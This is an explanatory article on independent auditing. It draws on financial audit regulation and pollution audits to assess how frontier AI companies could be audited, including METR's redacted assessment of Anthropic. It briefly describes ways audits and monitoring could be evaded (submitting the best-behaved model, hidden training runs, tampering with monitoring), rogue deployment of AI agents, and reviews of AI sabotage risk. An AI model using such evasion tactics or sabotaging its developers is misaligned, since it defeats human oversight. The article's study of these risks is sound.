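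Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, found that auditors open to PCAOB inspection did better work than auditors who were not. They warned more often that a client might not survive and reported a greater number of serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls, and their clients made less use of accounting choices that made profits look better. Before inspections began, the two groups showed no observable difference. The improvement appeared both in countries with their own audit regulator and in those without one.

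Governments did not decide at random whether to admit inspectors, so other differences between the countries could explain part of the gap. The measures of audit quality are also indirect. In *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality*, Aobdia compared common measures with the board's own inspection findings and found more deficiencies in audits where the auditor had warned that the client might not survive. An auditor may issue such a warning to protect itself after doing poor work. This casts doubt on the first of the three measures, although Aobdia found that several other common measures do track audit quality.

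Other researchers reached similar conclusions with different methods. Krishnan, Krishnan and Song (2017), in *PCAOB International Inspections and Audit Quality*, found fewer unusual accounting adjustments among the US-listed clients of foreign auditors around the time of the first inspections. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, studied companies in 55 countries that were not listed in the United States but shared an auditor with companies that were. Audits of these companies also improved, and they improved more after the auditor's first inspection than they had under the threat of one.

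#### Did investors believe the audits more?

An auditor's work may improve without outsiders noticing. Shroff (2019), in *Real Effects of PCAOB International Inspections*, therefore studied what happened to companies' finances after the PCAOB published its report on their auditor. Investors learn the result only when the report comes out, often long after the inspection, so the timing helps to separate the effect of informing them from any improvement the inspection itself made to the auditor's work.

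After a report found no deficiencies, the auditor's clients raised additional outside capital worth 1.4% of their assets and increased their investment by 0.5% of assets. For a company with $1 billion in assets, that is $14 million more capital and $5 million more investment. The effects were larger where no local regulator inspected auditors. The figures were 0.5% and 0.3% in an earlier version of the study, which covered 35 countries according to Shroff's business school, MIT Sloan, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

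*Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2015) compared companies that the American audit inspections reached at slightly different times. It found that share prices responded more strongly to a company's earnings news once the new oversight applied to its auditor, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more.

In both cases investors acted on a closed audit that another body had checked, though they saw only that body's summary. Neither study can show whether investors would have trusted the accounts even more if they could have read the working papers, because no country tried that.

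Oversight also did some harm. *Costs of Public Auditor Oversight* (Lamoreaux, Myers and Snow, 2024) found that after inspections began, companies were more likely to reach their profit targets by changing the business itself, for instance by cutting research. The pattern was stronger among companies that had less room to adjust their accounts. Closer scrutiny of the books apparently pushed some companies toward manipulation that auditors do not police, and innovation suffered.

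### The dispute over Chinese audit papers

Most of the governments that had refused inspectors eventually let them in. The board announced 16 agreements with foreign regulators between 2011 and 2017, according to *The Valuation Impact of PCAOB International Inspections on U.S. Multinational Corporations*. By September 2022, only mainland China and Hong Kong were still closed to inspectors, according to Securities Law Blog's *Final Rules On The Foreign Companies Accountable Act* (2022). The Chinese authorities said that audit papers could contain state secrets. Chinese companies kept selling shares in New York, and investors bought them knowing that no American inspector had seen the evidence behind the audits.

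The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which became law in December 2020, barred a company's shares from trading in the United States if a government obstructed inspections of its auditor for three years in a row. The rule threatened about 200 companies, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *US, China Agree on Protocol*.

In August 2022 the PCAOB and the Chinese authorities signed an agreement under which the board could choose which auditors to inspect without consulting the authorities, see complete working papers and question the auditors' staff. The PCAOB's *Fact Sheet* called the agreement "only a first step" and said the real test would come when inspectors arrived. Inspectors worked in China and Hong Kong from September to November, and in December the board decided that it had received full access, which reset the three-year clock.

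Gensler, who then chaired the SEC, stressed that this decision concerned access and did not assess the quality of the audits. Inspectors had found numerous deficiencies, as they had in other countries during the first year of inspections. In May 2023 the board published its first reports, on KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong. It had reviewed eight audits and found serious deficiencies in seven.

American officials insisted on their own inspection rather than accepting a Chinese regulator's assurance. They represented the investors who would lose money if the accounts were false, so they were closer to a counterparty than a neutral supervisor would have been. They could also withhold access to the world's largest stock market. Chinese companies and auditors had accepted closed audits for years, and opening them took a credible threat to cut off that access entirely.

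### When the inspector's own work is secret

The public cannot check the board's inspections either, because it cannot see how the board reaches its findings. The main figure in the board's reports is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion. For the four largest firms, that share was 26% in the inspections of 2022 and 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. At EY, it fell from 37% to 28% and then to 5%.

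CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) puts the odds that chance alone explains EY's latest improvement at 1 in 6,000. The auditors may have improved, but the SEC had also recently replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, cut its budget and made it reduce its staff. Audit firms can contest draft reports before publication, and the four reports were dated up to nine weeks apart this year, whereas they all had the same date a year earlier. The post suggests, in what it describes as speculation, that the PCAOB removed some of its inspectors' findings after firms objected.

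The law keeps the drafts, the firms' objections and the board's reasons confidential, so investors and the public cannot tell whether the figure reflects better audits or weaker inspections. A company's audit committee can ask its own auditor what changed between the draft and the final report, and Congress could probably demand the documents.

*Insights into auditor public oversight boards*, Hanlon and Shroff's survey of staff at these boards, summarizes earlier studies, most of which suggest that inspections improve audits and benefit the inspected auditors' clients. Hanlon and Shroff also warn that regulators who hope for a better-paid job in the private sector may be less effective. Most of the evidence comes from years when the board was stricter than it may be now.

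### Government inspections and audits that buyers commission

Government inspectors do not depend on the companies they inspect for business, so evidence about their work may not apply to auditors whom companies hire. That evidence still helps show whether outside checks can change conduct at all.

California's workplace safety agency selected some of its inspections in dangerous industries at random. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that the agency had inspected with 409 similar ones that it could have picked but did not. Injury rates fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 18%. The cost of injuries fell by 26% more. The researchers found no sign that the inspections led to job losses or put companies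 out of business.

More inspections are not always worth the money. Alongside the audit experiment in Gujarat, the researchers had the regulator inspect some plants more often. According to a project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, the improvements were costly because officials had to inspect and threaten many additional plants to get a few to clean up. The audit reform instead aimed to improve the quality of the information, and its effects on pollution were easier to see.

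Factory audits in international supply chains resemble AI audits more closely, because private firms carry them out. Global brands use them to find out whether suppliers employ children, block fire exits or underpay workers. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 such audits. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier rather than the buyer paid, when they had audited the same factory before, and when their team had less experience or training. The study did not assign auditors at random, and suppliers who pay for their own audits may differ from the rest. But the result fits the Gujarat experiment, and it suggests that an auditor's familiarity with a factory can weaken an audit regardless of who pays.

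An honest and independent audit can still do harm if it examines the wrong things. *Distortion by Audit* (Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz, 2024) studied purchasing by public bodies in Chile. The national comptroller used a scoring rule to decide whom to audit, so the study could compare bodies just above the threshold with very similar ones just below it. After an audit, public bodies used competitive auctions less and signed more contracts directly with a chosen supplier. Fewer firms competed for the work, and existing suppliers were more likely to win it.

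The audit procedure explains this result. Auctions have many formal rules that an auditor can check, while direct contracts have few. The comptroller's staff made more than twice as many checks on an auction as on a comparable direct contract, and found about twice as many infractions. Officials who wanted a clean audit learned to avoid auctions, even though they were more transparent. AI auditors could similarly discourage companies from keeping detailed test records if they criticise every flaw in those records but say little about a company that keeps hardly any.

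### Who should pay for audits of AI?

Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. In the meantime they would standardise the terms of engagement so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, impose a waiting period on people who move between auditors and AI companies, and require auditors to disclose financial ties. Gujarat's old rules included limits on repeat audits and the threat of decertification, but auditors still filed false reports on a large scale. Rules of this kind are probably effective only if someone checks the auditors' work.

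#### Insurers

An insurer that covers an AI company's liabilities could commission the audit itself and base the premium on the result. The insurer would lose money if the auditor missed a danger, so it would be in much the same position as the buyers in the supply-chain study, whose auditors reported more violations. An insurer with many clients could also compare auditors and drop the careless ones.

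The policy's payout limit weakens this incentive. If a policy pays out at most $100 million, the insurer loses the same amount whether an accident does $100 million or $10 billion of damage, so it has little reason to pay for research into the worst cases. Insurers may also decline to cover AI at all. Some have asked governments to let them exclude it from their policies, according to Brundage and colleagues, who urge a quick decision either way. An insurer that competes for AI companies' business might also become lenient, and it has no obvious reason to publish what its auditors find.

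#### Levies

A government could charge every large AI developer a fee to fund a body that inspects auditors. The PCAOB works roughly this way. Listed companies and brokers fund the board, but each company still hires its own auditor. The studies of foreign auditors suggest that this arrangement can improve audits and win investors' trust without changing who pays the auditor. That makes it the easiest of the three to add to the private audits AI companies already commission.

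Funding inspectors through a levy protects them from the companies but not from the government that sets their budget, as the changes at the PCAOB in 2025 and 2026 show. Publishing the inspectors' draft findings next to the final ones would make interference easier to see. Companies and auditors would probably object that drafts contain mistakes and trade secrets.

#### Pools run by a regulator

In a pool, AI companies would pay a fixed amount to a regulator, which would choose and pay the auditors. The best evidence favours this model, which the Gujarat researchers tested in a randomised experiment. They tentatively estimated benefits of $7,300 per plant and costs of $1,300, but warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions.

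The Gujarat experiment would be harder to copy for AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, and each visit took only a day or so. Few organisations can examine an advanced AI model, and each would need time to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need such time, as in financial auditing, but the supply-chain evidence indicates that auditors who return to the same client find fewer problems. A regulator would have to make assignments long enough for auditors to learn the business but short enough that they don't get too comfortable with the client.

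The fee also has to cover the cost of the audit. When the going rate in Gujarat fell below the cost of taking measurements, auditors supplied reports without taking any. For AI, an adequate fee might have to cover weeks of specialists' time and a large amount of computing power, and the regulator would need to know enough about testing to set it.

Back-checks may be the hardest part to copy. Two technicians who measure the same chimney should get similar answers, so a large gap suggests one of them is wrong. But two teams that test the same AI model for dangerous abilities may disagree because they used different methods or one team was more skilled. Back-checks would work best for narrower questions, such as whether a company ran the tests it reported and got the results it published. Companies would also have to give the second team the same access to the model and records as the first,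 and some already hesitate to admit one auditor.

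## What does an audit of an AI company examine, and how sure can it be?

The auditors in Gujarat had a short list of pollutants to measure. An auditor who arrives at an AI company first has to decide what to examine. Brundage and colleagues, in *Frontier AI Auditing*, would have auditors check the company's claims about safety and security, and judge its conduct against its own policies, the law and good practice in the industry. Their proposal covers four kinds of risk:

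- misuse, such as criminals using a model for cyberattacks
- behaviour that nobody intended, such as a model deleting important files
- theft or sabotage of models and data
- harm to users, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot

It leaves out slower changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

The auditors would examine the company's computing hardware and decisions as well as its models. An auditor who knows how many chips a company has and what they were used for may notice a training run that nobody mentioned. Interviews can show who approves a release and whether staff feel pressure to cut corners.

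### What the auditor can see

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, an auditor can only send questions and read the answers, much as a customer does. With grey-box access, the auditor can also see some of the model's internal calculations, such as the probability it gives to each possible next token, and can train the model further on chosen examples. With white-box access, the auditor can inspect the whole model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training).

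A fourth kind of access concerns the company more than the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls this "outside-the-box" access, which includes documents, code, training data and the results of internal tests. Brundage and colleagues add interviews with staff.

In 2024 Casper and colleagues found that audits of the most advanced AI systems had relied mainly on black-box access, and argued that this was not enough. Such audits can miss rare behaviour. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in every 10,000 attempts, an auditor who asks 1,000 times has only about a 10% chance of seeing it, but customers who ask a million times will get it about 100 times. An auditor who can read the model's probabilities can calculate how likely that answer is without waiting for it to appear.

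White-box access also allows stronger attacks. The auditor can calculate how small changes to a question would alter the answer, and use this to search for questions that defeat the safeguards instead of guessing. *Expanding External Access* cites newer experiments in which grey-box methods, including attacks on a model's internal states, found hidden behaviour and weaknesses that black-box sampling had missed.

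Auditors who read a company's documents can find problems that no test of the model would reveal. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, judged in May that part of a risk report by Anthropic did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of weaknesses in a staff survey.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box testing as the minimum that every auditor should have. Such testing works on any kind of model, is easy for auditors to repeat, and shows what the system does. These advantages matter when the aim is to prove that a danger exists, since one successful attack is enough. Passing black-box tests is much weaker evidence that no danger exists, which is usually what the company wants an auditor to confirm.

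With deeper access, an auditor may be able to work out a company's trade secrets, such as the model's design. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored computers. They also want test environments that stop the company from watching the tests, so that it cannot prepare its models for them. Casper and colleagues conclude that auditors should always state what access they had, because readers cannot interpret the result without knowing this.

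### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues turn that advice into a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each level describes how confident the auditor is in a conclusion, whether it is favorable or unfavorable to the company. For example, an auditor could be highly confident that a company's safeguards are poor.

| Level | Duration | Main access | Estimated cost | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
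|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box, plus a few internal documents | $300,000–600,000 | Possible already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box, internal documents, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box, and any process or decision | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
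| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident logs and inspection of hardware | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

They describe the costs as very uncertain, and the dates for the top two levels assume large investments in the necessary technology.

At AAL-1, a single organisation or small team examines one system. The auditors run their own tests for dangerous abilities, try to get around the safeguards, read the documents they receive and interview a few key staff. They also see the model's raw scores for possible next tokens, which *Expanding External Access* would count as grey-box access. They can find dangers that show up in standard tests, basic failures of the safeguards and obvious gaps between the company's policies and its documents. They are likely to miss abilities that only a skilled tester can draw out, and they are unlikely to detect deliberate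 concealment because they largely take the company's word.

A typical conclusion would be "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". This is close to the negative wording accountants use for limited assurance. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some professions would not call such an exercise an audit.

At AAL-2, accredited auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat a sample of the company's tests, read records of its decisions and compare the model they examined with the one customers use. This can expose carelessness, selective reporting of good results and rules that staff ignore. The auditors might conclude that they had reproduced the company's tests and that the company had followed its own release procedure. But they assume their sample is representative and that nobody is actively deceiving them, so they could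 miss a secret training run.

AAL-3 audits last for years, and the auditors may examine anything. Several accredited organisations take part, someone other than the audited company pays them, and a supervisory body reads their unredacted reports. The auditors follow major decisions as the company makes them and use compute accounting to look for undeclared work. They could therefore conclude that no undisclosed training run had exceeded an agreed size. They should catch most concealment, unless someone has tampered with the monitoring equipment or several parties are colluding.

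At AAL-4, auditors assume that a well-funded company is trying to cheat. Separately chosen teams make unannounced visits, take sample chips apart to look for tampering and offer rewards to whistleblowers. They also attack their own monitoring systems to test whether those systems can be fooled. They aim to detect even small hidden training runs, with enough certainty for a treaty between rival states. An entirely new method of evasion, or an unknown flaw in the cryptography, could still defeat these checks. An AAL-4 conclusion might be that hardware checks and cryptographic logs confirm that the company kept to agreed limits on training a model for dangerous tasks.

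Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for every company whose models are no more than about a year behind the best, and recommend that the leading companies reach AAL-2 soon. The levels are based on what the auditors saw and did, so a bank that reads an AAL-3 conclusion still has to decide whether to believe the auditors.

#### Which levels have auditors reached?

Auditors had done AAL-1 audits before the scale existed. One of the first, according to Brundage and colleagues, was METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage by its models. Fortune (2026) reports that AAL-1 resembles the outside tests AI companies already used.

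It is less clear whether anyone has reached AAL-2. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) describes a pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between mid-February and mid-March. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how the companies used those models. That is more than AAL-1 requires, but the assessment window was one month, and an AAL-2 assessment takes several months. METR does not appear to have given the pilot a level.

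No published assessment appears to have reached AAL-3 or AAL-4. The closest plan is for embedded assessments, which give outside evaluators access to a company's systems, staff and documents much like an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., GovAI, September 2026) reports that the heads of frontier AI companies had recently committed to hosting them. Until then, outsiders had mostly tested models through external interfaces before release.

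*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends giving evaluators the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments. It also calls for continuous work and detailed public reports at least every quarter. This would be a large step towards AAL-3, under which auditors could examine the whole company. But the minimum scope it proposes covers only three subjects: how the company monitors its internal AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models behave as intended.

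### Right about the model, wrong about the company

Auditors can describe one system accurately and still give readers a false picture of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it happens.

A company may submit the system that behaves best for the audit. AI companies run many models, including research versions, versions for particular customers and internal tools with more permissions than the public product. Suppose a company has five systems, and each has an independent 10% chance of a serious flaw. The chance that all five are sound is 59%. If an auditor picks one at random and proves that it is sound, the chance rises only to 66%. If the company knows which systems are sound and chooses one of those for the audit, the chance stays at about 59%.

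A system can also change after the audit. An auditor might find that a model cannot carry out a cyberattack, and a month later the company might let the same model search the web and run programs. The model's weights are the same, but the audit no longer describes the system customers use. Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to list the version and settings it depends on, and to lapse or drop to a lower level when those change in ways that matter.

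An auditor who tests the parts of an AI system separately can misjudge the whole. A model might refuse to write a complete attack program but help with several harmless-looking pieces in separate conversations, which the attacker then combines. An auditor who tests one conversation at a time would miss this. Testing the model alone can also make a system look more dangerous than it is, because filters and monitoring may keep a model with dangerous abilities from doing much harm.

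An AI company's product may be secure even if its laboratory is not. Suppose a company requires customers to log in, limits how much they can use its chatbot and watches for abuse, but leaves a copy of the model on a poorly protected research server. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of those safeguards. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two leading AI companies have had research secrets stolen, and they think there were probably more.

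They conclude that auditors should aim to assess the whole company, and that a report on one system should list the assumptions needed for its findings to apply more widely. But the wider the audit, the harder it is to know that nothing is missing. An employee can turn off a safety feature in moments or carry a model out of a data centre on a USB stick. The higher levels therefore rely on compute accounting and whistleblowers as well as on what the company hands over.

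### Errors in the auditor's own software

Even an honest auditor with full access and the right scope can reach a false conclusion because of a programming mistake. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) documented such mistakes in their own work. They checked five safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) on two small open models by changing the questions and seeing whether the scores changed when they should. For example, rewording a question should make little difference, while reversing its meaning should usually change the answer.

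Some of their changes never reached the models. One part of the software was supposed to relabel the answer options, but the part that scored the models ignored the new labels, so on two benchmarks none of these edits had any effect. The models would have seemed perfectly stable because they had received the same question twice. A check of a different part of the software had suggested that only 0.2% of the edits on one benchmark and 1.8% on the other were failing this way.

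The software that read the models' answers also failed. On one benchmark it could read only 44% of a model's replies and marked the rest wrong. When an edit led the model to phrase its replies differently, the score changed because the software could read more or fewer of them.

The most misleading number was a score of 0.99 on a test of social stereotypes. The software had treated the stereotyped sentence in each pair as the correct answer, so a score that looked like almost perfect fairness meant the model had chosen the stereotype 99% of the time. In another case, the correct answers always came first in the list, and a model scored a perfect 1.000.

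Li and colleagues introduced another error while fixing an earlier one. The new code scored a test of toxic language by comparing the probabilities of two possible answers, but it checked only the model's 50 most likely next tokens. On most questions neither answer was among them, so the code used a default. They noticed the error only when they inspected the individual probabilities.

The error margins could be wrong too. A model that answers the original version of a question correctly will probably also answer the edited version correctly, but some of the older code treated the two as unrelated. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.9, this makes the error margin for the difference between them about three times too wide. The evidence for this failure is weaker than for the others, because Li and colleagues had no direct before-and-after comparison.

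Even when the software worked, its results could be hard to interpret. On a test of bias, a model's score did not change at all when the researchers swapped the social groups in the questions. Nobody could tell from that number alone whether the model was perfectly fair or the test was not working for it, because the model had answered only 34% of the three-option questions correctly, about as many as by guessing.

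Li and colleagues then applied six checks to their ten results, one for each combination of benchmark and model. None passed all six, and none could have, because they had not fully implemented some of the checks. The failures are therefore not evidence that the benchmarks are bad. The study is also a single case, with 200 questions per benchmark, so it cannot show how common such errors are.

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) suggests that the problem is wider. It examined cybersecurity benchmarks for 15 kinds of failure, in 120 separate checks, and found that scores depended on the software around the model. A company that says its model passed a cyberattack test may be relying on such benchmarks.

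These errors are a reason to publish methods even if everyone trusts the auditor. An auditor who honestly but wrongly reports 0.99 for fairness misleads the bank in the earlier example as badly as the auditor it worried about, who might pass everyone. A second auditor who uses the same software will get the same wrong figure. Li and colleagues want auditors to publish a record of every error they found, including the original wrong figure, how they discovered it and how much the correction changed the result. Without this record, readers cannot tell whether an auditor found and fixed errors or never looked for them.

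Another problem with publishing everything is that companies could train their models on the test questions. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to do this. They also want auditors to document their work well enough that another auditor with the same access could repeat its main steps. An auditor could also publish the scoring software and the record of errors but keep the questions private. Outsiders could then find a reversed scoring rule, but not a badly written question.

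### Are these audits worth the cost?

The fees are small for a company that spends billions on computing power, but they add up. A developer that released four models in a year and commissioned an AAL-1 audit of each would pay between $1.2 million and $2.4 million. Careful companies would bear an expense that careless rivals avoided. Brundage and colleagues accept that audits will always cost something, but argue that the level of audit should match the risk, so that only the most dangerous systems need the most expensive audits. They expect automation to reduce some costs, and they want governments to buy only audited AI systems, which would press reluctant companies to accept audits.

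The supply of qualified auditors probably limits audits more than money does. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that its plan needs more evaluators without any loss of expertise or independence. AVERI, the institute Brundage helped launch, will not fill the gap by itself, since it plans some pilots but is "not trying to be the auditors exactly", as he wrote in *The Launch of AVERI*. Brundage and his colleagues propose to train and accredit academic researchers, and to let large professional firms hire specialists for particular tasks. They would also give auditors who act in good faith some legal protection, because a small firm that fears a lawsuit may refuse the riskiest clients.

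More auditors would not help much if they only worked through a checklist. Companies learn to satisfy whatever auditors measure, as public bodies in Chile did when they avoided auctions. A checklist for AI would also go out of date quickly. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Brundage and colleagues would fix the goals of an audit but let the methods change, and leave auditors free to follow up anything suspicious. A supervisory body could have a second auditor repeat some of the work. This approach is reasonable, but it depends on the same scarce experts. Few laws yet set out how safe a model has to be, and until they do, auditors will often check whether a company followed rules it wrote for itself.

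False comfort may be the most serious danger. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could miss the most important risks, or protect AI companies more than people. A company facing a lawsuit, for example, could cite a shallow audit as proof that it had taken care. Brundage and colleagues also oppose broad liability protection for companies in return for weak audits. Their main safeguard against false comfort is that every public summary should disclose the audit's scope, level and conclusion.

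Under the AAL scale, a company that offers little access can still publish a favourable conclusion at a low level, so disclosing the level works only if readers notice it as well as the conclusion. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) describes a stricter scheme, in which a system's overall rating is the lowest it receives at any stage of its development and use. If an auditor cannot rate part of a stage because the company did not give enough access, the whole system gets the lowest of the four ratings, below even a system that the auditor examined fully and found substandard.

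## Who gets to see the evidence behind an AI audit?

An auditor may see a lot of evidence but have to keep most of it secret. In 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then published its conclusions without most of the supporting evidence. A committee of the British Parliament asked for the missing material, but Anthropic refused to provide it.

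### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR wanted to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If AI systems help build better AI systems, progress could become too fast for companies and governments to handle safely. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team was at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

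Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's fuller list of what it saw, including benchmark scores for internal models, the computing power used in each area of training, and forecasts of a future model's performance. METR called this access unprecedented, but Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

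METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data. Taking no fee removes the pressure that spoiled the audits in Gujarat, where plants paid the auditors they chose, but the evaluator still needs the company's permission to get access. METR says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access and tokens, and any of them could stop. However, METR publicly criticised Anthropic's reports in May and November 2026, which is good evidence that it does not approve everything it reads.

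METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

Some of the evidence for these conclusions is public. Anthropic has its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that this score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low or its models were less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

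Outsiders who repeated this calculation using only public models might not reach the same answer. Mowshowitz notes that the released models could support a different explanation, in which one model was a sudden jump and the pace otherwise stayed the same. The internal models' scores make that explanation hard to defend.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. The report opens with such a notice. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential details that might help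 other developers move faster.

The report includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss, so readers can learn what kind of evidence is missing. METR warned, though, that some redactions were hard even to describe without giving away the secret. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop research from speeding up further. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would do so over the next year, but readers cannot see how it reached that finding, which is probably among the most important in the report for anyone who plans around it.

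METR also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. The bank in the earlier examples worried that its auditor might pass everyone. Here, even a reader who was certain that METR was honest might not know whether to agree with it. Suppose ten honest experts read the same evidence, and seven conclude that research is twice as fast while three conclude that it has barely changed. Someone who hears from only one of them cannot tell how divided they are.

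Six weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had proposed a stricter standard in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra accepts that outside scientists will generally have to trust evaluators not to lie, but argues that, as far as possible, they should be able to read the evidence and form their own views on difficult scientific questions rather than trust the evaluators' judgment. The public benchmark analysis meets that standard fairly well, but the redacted part of the assessment does not.

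### Two versions of one risk report

METR's access also let it compare what Anthropic told the public with what Anthropic wrote in private. In August, the company published a report on the risks from its models. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that, according to the public version, Claude now wrote a "large majority" of the code that went into Anthropic's products, and AI was significantly speeding up research but not yet doubling its pace.

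The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic's central estimate was a speed-up of just below two times. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators pointed to a speed-up of 1.97 times, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

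The public sentence matched Anthropic's best guess, but "less than two" covers 1.2 as well as 1.97, and a reader who assumed 1.2 would have been much less worried. The companies in the cheap-talk model did something similar when they truthfully reported a broad category but withheld the exact score.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. The review also found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This shows how a closed check can help people who never see the evidence. But the correction came almost three months after the original report, and it depended on someone outside the company reading both versions.

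### How much a redaction notice reveals

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, the pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, also has a redaction notice. The report examined the risk of "rogue deployment", in which AI agents inside a company operate outside its control. METR stated that the four companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report explicitly said so.

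Readers therefore know that they can see most of what mattered for the pilot report but not for the November assessment. Both notices are useful because METR was free to write either. Once evaluators routinely have this right, readers can treat a missing notice as a warning sign.

The subject matter probably explains much of the difference between the two reports. An evaluator can describe how a company supervises its AI agents without revealing how it trains them, but a study of research speed depends on the figures about training and computing power that companies guard most closely.

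A redaction notice covers only what somebody removed from the text, not evidence that a company left out of a report from the start. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns an Anthropic risk report from February 2026, records that Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any specific redactions. But the risk report relied heavily on evidence the public could not see, including internal tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published that evidence.

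In its original review, METR discovered that Anthropic's summary of the survey had counted one missing answer as a "no". Someone who had read only the summary would probably not have noticed the miscount. METR accepted the report's conclusion that the risk was very low because it had other evidence, such as its own tests of the model. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had to rely on the report's evidence alone.

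In some earlier work, METR had also checked the redactions. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) compared redacted and unredacted drafts and judged that the redactions were justified on balance and accurately marked. In March, METR (2026) reviewed the unredacted version of a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its users or developers, and its review also covered the redactions in the public version. These reviews give the public a second opinion on whether the secrecy is reasonable, which is more than a notice offers, but the public still has to take that opinion on trust.

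### Parliament asks for the rest

On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Pip White, Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland. Byrne gave the company a week to hand over METR's full report or explain each redaction (Faisal, 2026, *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*).

White (2026) replied on 4 December, the day of the deadline, that Anthropic would not provide the unredacted report or the missing information. White said the redactions had removed commercially sensitive information that could accelerate other developers, but gave this reason for the redactions as a whole and did not discuss them individually. White wrote, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing. White added that Anthropic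 broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and that the committee was right to examine the subject.

Byrne (2026) replied the same day, narrowing the request to a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne recognised the case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to the committee in confidence. The committee has to judge the risks to the country, and Anthropic itself had called the findings serious. Byrne also thought the company's reasoning reinforced the concern that AI developers put competition ahead of public safety.

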